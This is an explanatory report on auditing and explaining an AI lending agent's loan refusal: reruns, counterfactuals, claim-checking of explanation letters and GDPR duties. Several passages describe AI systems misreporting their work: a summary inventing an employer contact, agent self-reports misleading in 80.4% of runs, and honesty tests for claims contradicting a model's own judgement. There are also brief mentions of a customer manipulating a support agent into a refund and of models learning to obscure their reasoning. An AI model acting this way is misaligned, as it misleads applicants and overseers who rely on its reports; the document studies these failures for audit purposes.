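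Ul Haq and colleagues measured how much this variation matters in screening job applicants by having two models score the same 572 CVs seven times. On average, a single run left out 18% of the candidates who belonged on the five-person shortlists with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30% with GPT-6 Luna. Adding a demographic detail or a name to a CV pushed out 4–15% of shortlisted candidates with Sol and 25–50% with Luna. Someone who compared single runs could easily have reported discrimination that was mostly noise, or missed discrimination that the noise concealed.

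However, a refusal is more like a verdict on whether a candidate is suitable than like a ranking, and the models' suitability verdicts were much steadier. Only 1.7% and 5.6% of them differed from the usual verdict on the same CV. Many loan decisions are probably just as stable, with most of the variation in borderline cases.

Agents that use tools have more opportunities to vary. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. The share of cases in which every run ended in the same decision ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on the model and task. But a few matching runs are weak evidence of stability. If an agent refuses an application 90% of the time, the probability that three runs all give the same answer is $0.9^3+0.1^3$, or 73%. With eight runs, the probability falls to 43%.

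### When the lender can't restore the original run

Rerunning the agent requires the original model, which the provider may have retired or changed. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment on credit data in which a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the new model couldn't reproduce the original refusal. Han also warns that fixing the version of a hosted model doesn't preserve everything around it, so recording the version is necessary but may not be enough.

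A rerun on the current model is still useful. It shows the applicant what would help if she applied again today, since the current model would handle the new application. But the lender should present the result as advice about a future application, not as the reason for the old refusal.

Live tools cause a similar problem. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes "mock" replay, in which the agent receives the recorded tool results, from "live" replay, in which it queries systems that may have changed since. To explain a past refusal, the lender needs the recorded results. If it fetched the credit file again in January and found a new late payment, it would no longer be testing the November decision.

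In a rerun, the agent may make a call that has no recorded result. If the applicant's contract is changed to permanent, for example, the agent might ask whether she has finished her probation period, which it never asked in the original run. Khatchadourian recommends setting a rule for such calls in advance. The lender could prepare a plausible answer or count the run as unresolved, but it shouldn't let the agent send the question to her real employer.

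### When the comparison itself misleads

#### Facts that act together

Changing one fact at a time can miss causes that work in combination. The applicant in the first section had a large unpaid debt and no job. Changing either fact alone would have almost no effect on the decision, and only a rerun that changed both would show what decided the case.

If the agent instead refuses only when two problems occur together, removing either one leads to approval, so each has an effect close to 1 and the effects add up to nearly 2. Shah deals with this by splitting the credit between the two problems, as SHAP does. In a simulation where a bad outcome required two steps to go wrong, this method gave the steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

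In our applicant's case, the contract had little effect while the debt was on file. It might matter more without the debt, when the agent still refused 4 times out of 20. The lender could find out with a fourth set of runs that changed both facts.

If none of the changes alters the decision, the agent may no longer be using the applicant's details. Han reports that a system can reproduce its credit decisions perfectly and yet have lost the ability to distinguish between applicants. In that case, the refusal is due to a fault in the system rather than anything about the applicant.

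#### Impossible people

A changed file can describe someone who couldn't exist. When Wachter and colleagues had a program search for changes that would give law students an average predicted grade, it proposed raising one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. If a lender changes an applicant's contract to "permanent" but the payslip still lists the job as temporary, the lending agent could refuse the loan because the documents look forged. The lender would then wrongly conclude that a permanent contract doesn't help. Reading the agent's reasoning in some of the reruns is a sensible check, though that reasoning may be incomplete.

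Less obvious mismatches are harder to avoid. People with permanent jobs may tend to earn more, so an applicant who gets one may not match the edited file. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treated facts as independent, partly because it is hard to model accurately how facts affect each other.

#### Several correct answers

Suppose another applicant could get a loan either by earning €900 more a month or with a contract that lasted 30 months longer. Someone has to decide which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people:

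$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Here $x$ is the original file, $x'$ is the changed one, and $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of fact $k$. Half of all people are within one MAD of the middle value. If the MAD is €600 for income and 12 months for contract length, the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, so the higher income counts as the smaller change. The formula doesn't measure which change would be easier for this applicant to make.

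A lender could also choose the answer that suits it best, such as a true statement about income that draws attention away from an equally true one about nationality. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves a characteristic such as race unchanged is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

#### Cost

The invented lender needed 60 runs to test two facts. Testing ten facts separately would take 220, and testing every combination would take 20,480. More tests also produce more false alarms. With 95% margins, about one in 20 irrelevant facts will appear to matter, so the lender should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

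### What usually happens and what happened this time

The reruns measure how the agent tends to decide this application, but the applicant asked about one decision. The agent still refused in 4 of 20 reruns when the debt was left out, so it might have refused her that time even without the debt.

The refusal rates limit how likely this is. If someone could fix the random choices in each of 100 runs and repeat every run with and without the debt, then at the rates in the table, 95 runs would end in refusal with the debt and 20 without it. At most 5 of those 20 could end in approval with the debt on file, so 15 to 20 of the 95 refusals would have happened anyway. The debt therefore made the difference in 75 to 80 of the 95 refusals, or about 79% to 84%. These figures don't include the margins of error.

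Nobody can pair the runs like this with an ordinary hosted model. Shah notes that keeping the random choices matched is hard once the texts diverge. The lender can honestly write that the debt very probably decided the case, but not that it certainly did.

If the agent had refused the applicant in only 3 of the 20 reruns with the original facts, the best explanation would have been bad luck. No fact about the applicant would explain a decision that the agent usually doesn't make, and the lender ought to reconsider the refusal.

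### Attributing the outcome to a step

Developers use reruns to find out which step of a run caused a failure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the common approach, which is to delete or replace one step, continue the run from there, and compare the outcomes. Reruns help because the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that determined it, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) observes. In an example from Shah, a customer tricks a support agent into issuing a refund, and the agent makes that decision one step before it issues the refund.

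Reading the trace is a poor substitute for rerunning the agent. On a benchmark cited by Shah and in *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), the best language models found the responsible step from the logs alone only about 14% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues instead tried three alternatives for each step in failed runs and held a step responsible if at least one alternative led to success. They found working repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). On three of their four sets of tasks, though, they had a model predict the results of each change rather than running it.

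Their rule would also work poorly for the lending agent. The agent approves the unchanged application once in 20 runs, so testing three changes that have no effect on its decision would still produce at least one approval about one time in seven.

Shah instead compares how often the outcome changes when the same model redoes a step many times and continues each run to the end. Redoing an early step also means redoing everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. The method therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh attempt still makes a clear difference to the outcome. It found the right step in a small simulation with a known cause.

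This wouldn't identify a step that caused the refusal in the loan case. Rerunning the agent from the first step changes the outcome in only one of 20 runs, and rerunning it from a later step would probably change it no more often. The refusal results from the facts the agent received rather than from chance at one step, so the lender learns more by changing those facts.

Step-by-step methods can still reduce the computation this takes. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before a chosen decision fixed, edits only the model's input at that point, and samples the decision repeatedly. It avoids full reruns because they take a lot of computation and can diverge for unrelated reasons. The lender could keep steps 1 to 4, delete the debt from the credit file in step 5, and see what the agent decides next. Sampling only the next action would miss later effects, for example when a debt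 prompts the agent to look up something else.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactuals

Instead of rerunning the agent, a lender could ask the model what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models answer this kind of question. In one task, the models judged from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected each model's answer for all 1,920 possible combinations, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to change a person's details so that it would give the opposite answer.

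The suggested changes usually worked, but they were far larger than necessary. Those from OpenAI's o3 worked every time on all three tasks, but on average they exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance between two cases. When o3 had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house available 46% of the time. This is like telling our applicant that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract, double the salary and no debts.

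When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would change the decision, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest possible change 15% of the time with this instruction and 3% of the time without it. An applicant who made one of the failed changes would get the same decision again.

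The models don't seem to have tried to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of one model's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found that the model often referred to some other model's decisions and never tried to predict its own. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models would classify them differently. Larger models did better, with the success rate rising 12 points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success and a model's general ability. The results may differ because replacing "terrible" with "great" is easier than finding the exact income at which a decision changes. The loan case includes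 both numbers, such as income, and descriptions, such as "settled".

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits then more closely matched the passages that people considered important, but they changed the models' answers less often. A lender that used this method could get explanations that look better to its staff but are less accurate.

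Ordinary explanations contain some information about how a model would treat other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models by having other models predict how they would answer after up to two facts changed. Seeing the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and 100%. A rise from 70% to 76%, for instance, would close 20% of the gap. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than steer it into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer.

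That explanation sounded principled, and only the second run showed it was wrong. A lender can still ask its agent which facts might have changed a refusal, to quickly decide what to test first. The agent in our applicant's case would probably have suggested the contract, so the lender should also test facts that the agent read but didn't mention.

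## Checking a summary before it is sent

The lender's draft letter gives the applicant's short contract as the reason for the refusal, but the reruns point to her settled phone debt. The draft also says that the agent contacted her employer, which the agent never did. An employee who only proofread the letter could easily miss both mistakes, because both statements are plausible.

### Scoring the draft

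A more thorough check has four steps:

1. Split the draft into single claims.
2. Match each claim to a logged event.
3. Test whether the event supports the claim.
4. Test whether the draft names the deciding factors as reasons.

Comparing the claims with the trace yields claim support, a measure of record fidelity:

$$\text{claim support}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Comparing the draft with the reruns yields factor coverage:

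$$\text{factor coverage}=\frac{\text{deciding factors named as reasons}}{\text{deciding factors found}}$$

The draft contains six claims:

| Claim | Closest event in the trace | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent used her income | Step 3, reading the payslip | Yes |
| 2. It used her employment contract | Step 4, reading the contract | Yes |
| 3. It used her credit file | Step 5, fetching the file | Yes |
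| 4. It confirmed the end date with her employer | Step 4, reading the contract | No |
| 5. The contract ends in five months | Step 4, end date of 30 April 2027 | Yes |
| 6. The lender refused because her income is not secure | Step 6, written reasoning | Yes |

Claim support is 5/6, or 0.83, and deleting claim 4 raises it to 1. Factor coverage stays at 0 because the only deciding factor found in the reruns was the settled debt, which the draft doesn't give as a reason. Claim 3 mentions the credit file but doesn't indicate that something in it counted against her. Claim 6 counts as supported because the agent did write that sentence, regardless of the rerun results.

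Neither score is safe to use as a simple pass mark. A letter with one invented claim out of 30 still scores 0.97 for claim support, but if that claim is that the lender contacted the applicant's employer, she would be just as alarmed to read it. Claim support also depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims. If claims 1 to 3 counted as one, the draft would score 0.75. A letter that gave every fact in the file as a reason would have perfect factor coverage, so the lender also needs to look for stated reasons that made no difference in the reruns.

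Each claim should get one of the three verdicts that Zhao (2026) distinguishes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*: the records support it, contradict it, or can't decide it. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email without a logged approval contradicts this, but only if the approval log is complete, since the approval might otherwise be missing from the log. Likewise, the trace contradicts claim 4 only if the trace is complete. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the log's entries, but not that the log contains everything that happened. Zhao recommends comparing the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's.

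### The corrected letter

After the check, the lender could send this:

> Our AI agent refused your application for a €6,000 loan on 30 November 2026. No employee took part in the decision. The agent read your payslip, your employment contract and your credit file. It very probably refused because of a €180 phone debt from 2021, although your credit file correctly shows that you have paid it. When we ran the agent again on your application, it refused in 19 of 20 runs with the debt on file and in 4 of 20 without it. We can't be certain that the debt decided the outcome the first time. In its notes, the agent gave a different reason, which was that your contract ends in five months and your income is therefore not secure for the term of the loan. When we changed your contract to a permanent one, the agent still refused in 17 of 20 runs, so a permanent contract alone would probably not have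 got you the loan. The agent also noted that you can afford the repayments on your current pay. You can give us your side, contest the decision and have an employee review it.

Factor coverage is now 1. Claim support is also 1 if the lender has stored the reruns, since the trace of the original run contains no evidence for those figures. "No employee took part" is another claim about something that didn't happen, so the lender should check it against staff login records as well as the agent's log.

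The letter gives both the tested reason and the one in the agent's notes. If the lender left out the reason in the notes and the applicant later obtained them, she would have two conflicting reasons and no explanation of the conflict, much as CK did in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case.

A €180 debt that the applicant has paid is a poor reason to refuse her. Writing this letter ought to make the lender uneasy about the refusal itself, which correcting the explanation doesn't fix.

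### How well automatic checkers work

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim. A language-model judge can do the same job from written instructions. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker that combines the answers of three models on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled. It accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones, which put it level with the best published systems. Two of the three models, used alone, accepted almost 90% of the supported claims but caught only about two thirds of the unsupported ones. (Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker.)

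A single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text is especially hard to catch. In a set of news summaries where this was the typical error, a checker that combines models caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of those models used alone caught 21.

These rates would create a lot of work for a lender. If it checked 1,000 letters with six claims each, and 2% of the claims were unsupported, the combined checker would catch 93 of the 120 unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 1,060 supported ones. Only 8% of its warnings would be correct, and employees would soon learn to ignore them. The claims in a loan letter are probably easier to check than many in the benchmark, so a real lender might do better.

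A checker with access to the whole trace may still miss errors in the letter. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer-service agent and told a fairly small model to check every step. The model caught all 200 faults that affected only the steps and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. In other runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The model caught one of these promises every time, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. The employer contact in claim 4 is a similar invention.

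Mohammadi also shows that a test can make a checker look better than it is. A model that read only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 34% to 76% of faults that it could not see, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. A lender should therefore test a checker on pairs of letters, one correct and one with a planted mistake, and compare how often it flags each kind.

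Agreement figures can mislead. In *AgentLTL*, a rule-based check and a language-model judge agreed on whether the records supported an answer in 77.6% of 1,917 traces. Both returned "no" so often that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

### Evidence ledgers

The results are better when the checker has to look up the evidence for each claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SAURON, that requires every claim to come with a pointer to its source. The software retrieves that source itself, compares exact values mechanically, and sends anything that needs interpretation to a separate model that receives only the claim and the passage. In one example, the source cited for a claim that an agent emailed a report doesn't exist, so the software rejects the claim.

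They tested SAURON and several other judges on 637 pairs of agent runs, each with a faulty version and a clean one:

| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full trace | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, without the trace | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric, without the trace | 51% | 68% |

Without the trace, the judges did little better than guessing, or worse. With the trace, they improved a great deal but still did worse than the system that checked claims one at a time. However, Sanayei and colleagues planted these faults, and all the runs came from one model doing personal-assistant tasks. On two sets of real agent errors, SAURON located 73% and 43% of the places people marked.

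SAURON keeps a receipt for each verdict, which makes it a kind of evidence ledger, a record that links every claim to its evidence and the result of the check. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) adds a suggested action for the author. An entry for claim 4 might read "employer contact; step 4; does not support; delete".

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) draws the links as a graph, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the actions and files behind it. Ordinary code extracts the records, but a language model groups and connects them. A reviewer who finds no link between the refusal and the credit file therefore has to open the records to tell whether the agent ignored the file or the language model failed to draw the link. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions and don't report error rates.

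The letter also has to be checked against the original trace. An agent's report on its own work isn't independent evidence, and Smyth and colleagues found such reports misleading in 80.4% of the runs where the agent had left files unread. Comparing the letter with a structured report that other software extracted from the trace isn't enough either, because the letter will repeat any mistake in that report. Vineis and colleagues had language models compare explanations with extracted reports, but relied on people to judge them against the original traces.

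### When the summariser and the checker share blind spots

Lenders often confirm employment details with employers. A summariser trained on many accounts of this might report that it happened when it didn't, and a checker trained on the same accounts might accept the claim.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap on entailment questions. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions, each of which 100 people had also answered. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, when independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such question in the whole set. If $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

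$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

independent votes. The whole panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous panel would approve some false claims.

Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim in terms of their separate error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

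$$P(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, which read the models' judgements from their internal states, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If each model accepts 23% of false claims, both accept 11.7% of them at the higher correlation, 9.9% at the lower one, and 5.3% with no correlation. Lower error rates matter more than using models from different families. Both models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's text.

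A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return a probability instead of text, and found that the two made errors in the same places.

A second model can still find more mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in software and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

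Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no correct answers. The lender asks the checker about a claim and its opposite, such as "the agent contacted the employer" and "the agent did not contact the employer". If the checker accepts both, it must be wrong about one. Across their datasets, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their answers. It misses the error when a checker accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

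Where possible, the lender should use a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, ordinary code can search the tool calls for a message to anyone outside the company, and the result won't be affected by how often employers receive such messages.

### Testing whether the letter predicts the agent

None of these checkers measures factor coverage, and models that see only the record often miss the decision that matters. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to identify which decision in a coding session the user later objected to. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Organising the record by activity raised the scores of seven models, but none scored above 0.52.

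A simulatability test checks whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the system will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. A reader first sees the original case, the decision and an altered case, and predicts the decision on the altered case. The reader then receives the explanation and predicts again. If the predictions improve, the explanation was useful.

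For the loan, the altered cases could be the applicant's file without the debt and the same file with a permanent contract. Someone who believed the draft letter would predict a refusal without the debt and an approval with the permanent contract, and would usually be wrong both times. The corrected letter includes both outcomes, so the lender would have to test it on new cases, such as an unpaid €180 debt or a debt of €900. A fair test would give the reader only the letter and the altered files, since the applicant won't have the trace.

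In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) produced such cases automatically. An investigating agent finds odd behaviour in a model, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and runs the model again after each. In one example, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two of the function's parameters. The researchers count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate moves by 15 or less. By that rule, the phone debt (75 points) affected the refusal and the contract (10 points) did not.

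In one set of tests, none of three tools that read a model's internal activations improved another model's predictions. Written explanations did somewhat better in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Most of these tests use language models as readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses people, who are a better stand-in for an applicant.

### Honesty testing

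A false statement in a letter may be a mistake, or it may contradict what the model that wrote it had itself concluded. In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed honesty testing as a new area of software engineering to tell these apart. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the time, in a situation that requires faithful communication. In a game that involves bluffing, for instance, a false claim is not a bug. Formally, there is a bug if

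$$F(x)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad S(j_p,p)\neq S(y,p)\ \text{for some statement } p$$

where $F(x)=1$ means that the situation requires faithfulness, $S(j_p,p)$ is 1 if the model judged $p$ to be true and 0 if it judged it false, and $S(y,p)$ is the same for its output.

Suppose the draft includes the claim "the agent contacted the employer". If the summariser's original reasoning contains "the agent only read the contract", there is an honesty bug. If the summariser misread the trace and believed that the contact took place, the letter is false but there is no honesty bug. If the lender can't see the original reasoning, which is the only direct evidence the test accepts, the verdict is "inconclusive". Answers to follow-up questions can serve as indirect evidence if the tester can justify relying on them. Since many providers hide the reasoning, lenders would often get an inconclusive result.

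A summariser that misread the trace may need clearer or more complete input, while one that contradicted its own judgement may need different instructions or have to be replaced. Xiao and colleagues warn against training a model on the same reasoning that the test is used to check, because the model may learn to obscure it.

Honesty testing wouldn't catch the draft's more serious fault, leaving out the phone debt, because the definition of dishonesty excludes omissions. The agent's reasoning also agrees with its decision, so the test would find no conflict even if the reasoning missed the real cause. The proposal also assumes that the original reasoning reflects the model's judgement, and so far it has no test results.

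### What human reviewers add

People are most useful where the evidence is clear but its meaning is disputable. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 cases in which SAURON and human judges disagreed on one set of tasks. In all but three, the disagreement was about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed, and SAURON was usually too literal. An employee checking a summary could similarly decide that "your contract runs out in spring" is a fair paraphrase of an end date in April.

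A reviewer also needs to know which claim is in doubt. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a model judge and people agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 78.6% of 224 agent runs. When both found one, they agreed exactly on the types in only 58.2% of cases. A warning that something in a letter is wrong, with no further detail, could lead the reviewer to check the wrong sentence, whereas a ledger entry shows the claim beside its evidence.

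People can also decide that a settled €180 debt is a bad reason for a refusal and overturn it, which none of the tools can do, but they need the authority to change the decision. An employee who only approves letters has not reviewed the decisions in them, and the lender couldn't use that approval to argue that the refusals weren't solely automated.

### Sampling when there are many letters

Software can match claims to events for every letter, but a lender that sends thousands can't have people read them all. Reviewers should read a random sample to estimate how many faulty letters get through. They should also read higher-risk letters, such as those that give an unusual reason or come from a new model version, but keep the two groups separate because mixing them would distort the estimate.

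A clean sample proves less than it seems to. If reviewers find no faults in $n$ random letters, the upper end of the 95% range for the true rate is

$$1-0.025^{1/n}$$

which is 3.6% for 100 letters. A lender that sends 2,000 letters a month could still be sending 72 faulty ones. With 1,000 clean letters, the limit falls to about 0.4%.

The lender can reduce the number of reruns by first screening the facts with five runs of each version instead of 20, so that testing ten facts takes only 55 runs. Suppose it follows up any fact whose removal leads to at least three approvals out of five. The phone debt would pass this screen 94% of the time, while a fact that made no difference would pass about once in 860 tries. The screen would often miss weaker factors, so finding nothing isn't a reason to tell the applicant that nothing in her file mattered.

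### Which failures should block a letter

The seriousness of a failure depends on what the applicant might do or believe because of it, which an average score doesn't capture.

| What the check finds | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| A claim that the records contradict, or someone else's personal data | Block the letter and correct it |
| A deciding factor that the letter doesn't give as a reason | Block the letter and add the factor |
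| A stated reason with little or no effect in the reruns | Block the letter until it presents the reason as the agent's note, with the result of the test |
| A refusal that the agent rarely repeats, or one based on a misread fact | Block the letter and reconsider the decision |
| A claim that the records can't decide | Delete it, or tell the applicant that the records don't settle it |
| No reruns, because the provider has retired the model | Send the letter, and state that nobody could test the agent's reason |

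Blocking a letter doesn't stop the one-month deadline. Article 12 of the GDPR lets a controller take up to two further months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must explain the delay to the person within the first month. A lender that knows its agent's reasons need testing should start the reruns when the request arrives.

### Correcting a letter that has already gone out

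If the lender had sent the original draft and discovered the mistakes two months later, it would probably have to correct them promptly under the GDPR's general rules, although the GDPR has no special procedure for wrong explanations. Article 5 requires a controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, and "We confirmed the end date with your employer" is a false statement about the applicant. The lender also hasn't met its duty to explain the principles it actually applied until she has a correct explanation.

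The lender should write to her without waiting for a complaint, and name the mistake instead of quietly sending a new version:

> In our last letter, we told you that your employer had confirmed the end date of your contract. That was wrong. We have not contacted your employer.

The same letter should correct the reason for the refusal and offer a new review by an employee. The applicant may have spent the two months looking for a permanent job, or let a complaint deadline pass because the stated reason seemed fair. The lender shouldn't enforce any of its own deadlines that ran while she had the wrong reason.

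If the lender has passed the false statement on, for instance to an ombudsman, Article 19 generally requires it to tell the recipient about the correction. If the letter disclosed another person's data, that is a personal data breach, and the lender must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The lender then has to find out whether other applicants were sent letters with the same kind of mistake. The rewriting step that changed "employment contract" to "employer" may have made the same change in every letter about a fixed-term contract. The lender can search its sent letters for claims of contact with an employer and compare each claim with the tool calls. It should add the faulty letter to the test set for the next version of the software, and keep a copy with the correction and the search results.

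## What recipients understand and can do with the explanation

After reading the lender's letter, our applicant should be able to say which of her data the agent used, predict how a change in her circumstances would affect the decision, notice a mistake and decide whether to object. The corrected letter gives her the information she needs to do this, but she might misread "the agent still refused in 17 of 20 runs" as referring to 20 other applicants and conclude that the lender rejects nearly everyone.

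Only a test with readers would show whether people make that mistake, and researchers seldom run such tests. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys that both found researchers had tested only about a fifth of explanation methods on people. The FCA's experiment on credit decisions is one of the exceptions.

### What lawyers found missing

State and colleagues asked lawyers instead of borrowers. They approached about thirty GDPR experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts imagined advising a bank whose scoring model had refused a customer a loan, and judged the explanations the bank would send. They saw two refusals, one of a customer who really was high-risk and one of a customer the model had misjudged.

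Every expert saw a chart of how much each fact mattered on average across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of similar customers who would have got the loan, and a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
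|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of each fact | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP chart for this customer | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| Similar customers who would have been approved | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| Refusal rule and approval rule | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The chart of averages did worst. One expert who tried to use it to argue that the customer was creditworthy wrote that it "does not seem possible to build up a coherent argument" from the chart alone.

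The table of similar customers did best. Customers could use it to check that the bank had entered their data correctly and to get an idea of what to improve before applying again. One expert thought it would make a customer happy but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. For example, a customer who learns that a longer job history would have secured the loan still doesn't know whether the bank treats foreign applicants worse.

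Even the lawyers struggled with the explanations, so ordinary borrowers would probably do no better. In the interviews, they asked for plain text alongside the charts, and one also wanted readers to be able to open more detail when they needed it. Two interviewees argued strongly that the bank should add a justification, because the explanations covered how the model reached its result but not why the bank was entitled to decide that way. One complained that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make.

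The study by State and colleagues had only nine participants, too few for percentages to mean much, and they judged charts and tables from a scoring model, not a letter explaining an agent's decision. They wanted the same information whether the model had judged the customer correctly or not. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could tell the correct refusal from the mistaken one using the explanations alone, which a refused borrower would need to do to spot an error.

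In *JudgmentLens* (2026), interviews and a questionnaire with 34 participants suggested that readers of court judgments also need to see how the outcome follows from the evidence and reasoning, and that simpler legal vocabulary isn't enough. One participant demanded that an AI interpretation "pinpoint the exact line in the original judgment text". Participants had trouble working out what to prepare after reading a judgment.

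The lender could easily act on both points. It already has a record that links each claim in the letter to an event in the trace, so it could let the applicant click from "a €180 phone debt" to the entry in her credit file. The corrected letter says she can contest the decision but not where to write, what to send or by when, and the lender could add those details.

### Why a well-written letter can mislead

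Two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested wrote more coherent but less faithful summaries than people did, so readers can't judge a letter's accuracy by how well it reads. That comparison didn't measure trust, so it doesn't show how much fluency affects borrowers' trust in a letter.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that some explanations are worse than none. Many methods explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour. A tiny change in the input can then change the explanation greatly without changing the decision. Two nearly identical applicants could get different reasons for the same refusal, and each would believe that the lender had been transparent.

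Our applicant might well find the lender's first draft more convincing than the corrected letter. The draft gives one familiar reason and sounds certain, while the corrected letter gives two conflicting reasons and expresses doubt. If the lender chose between them by asking readers which they trusted, it could send the false draft.

### What controllers have supplied in practice

Many people may not have received any explanation. For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) surveyed the data protection authorities of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway between December 2020 and July 2021, and 21 of the 30 replied. They asked the authorities what controllers generally provide when someone makes an access request about an automated decision, and what controllers need to provide for the information to be meaningful.

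| Information | Authorities that said controllers generally provide it | Authorities that considered it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 100% | 88% |
| Data obtained from elsewhere | 64% | 81% |
| Data inferred about the person | 67% | 81% |
| Category or profile assigned to the person | 58% | 88% |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 30% | 69% |
| The algorithm's code | 0% | 6% |

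The GDPR expressly requires controllers to provide information about "the logic involved". The item closest to this is a description of how the algorithm works, but only three of the ten authorities that answered said controllers generally provide one. Information about consequences is also compulsory but was scarce. One of eight authorities said controllers list advantages and disadvantages, and four of eight said they tailor the information to the person. Ten authorities reported that controllers cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access.

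These figures are shares of authorities, not of replies to requests, and each figure for actual practice rests on 10 to 12 answers. The authorities also had few relevant complaints to draw on, as only Malta's and Spain's mentioned any about automated decisions, with one case each. In the Spanish case, a payment company refused a man a credit card and then answered his access request without telling him that an automated system had made the decision or explaining its logic. The authority ordered a complete answer. People who don't know that their refusal was automated are unlikely to ask how the system reached it, which may partly explain why complaints were rare.

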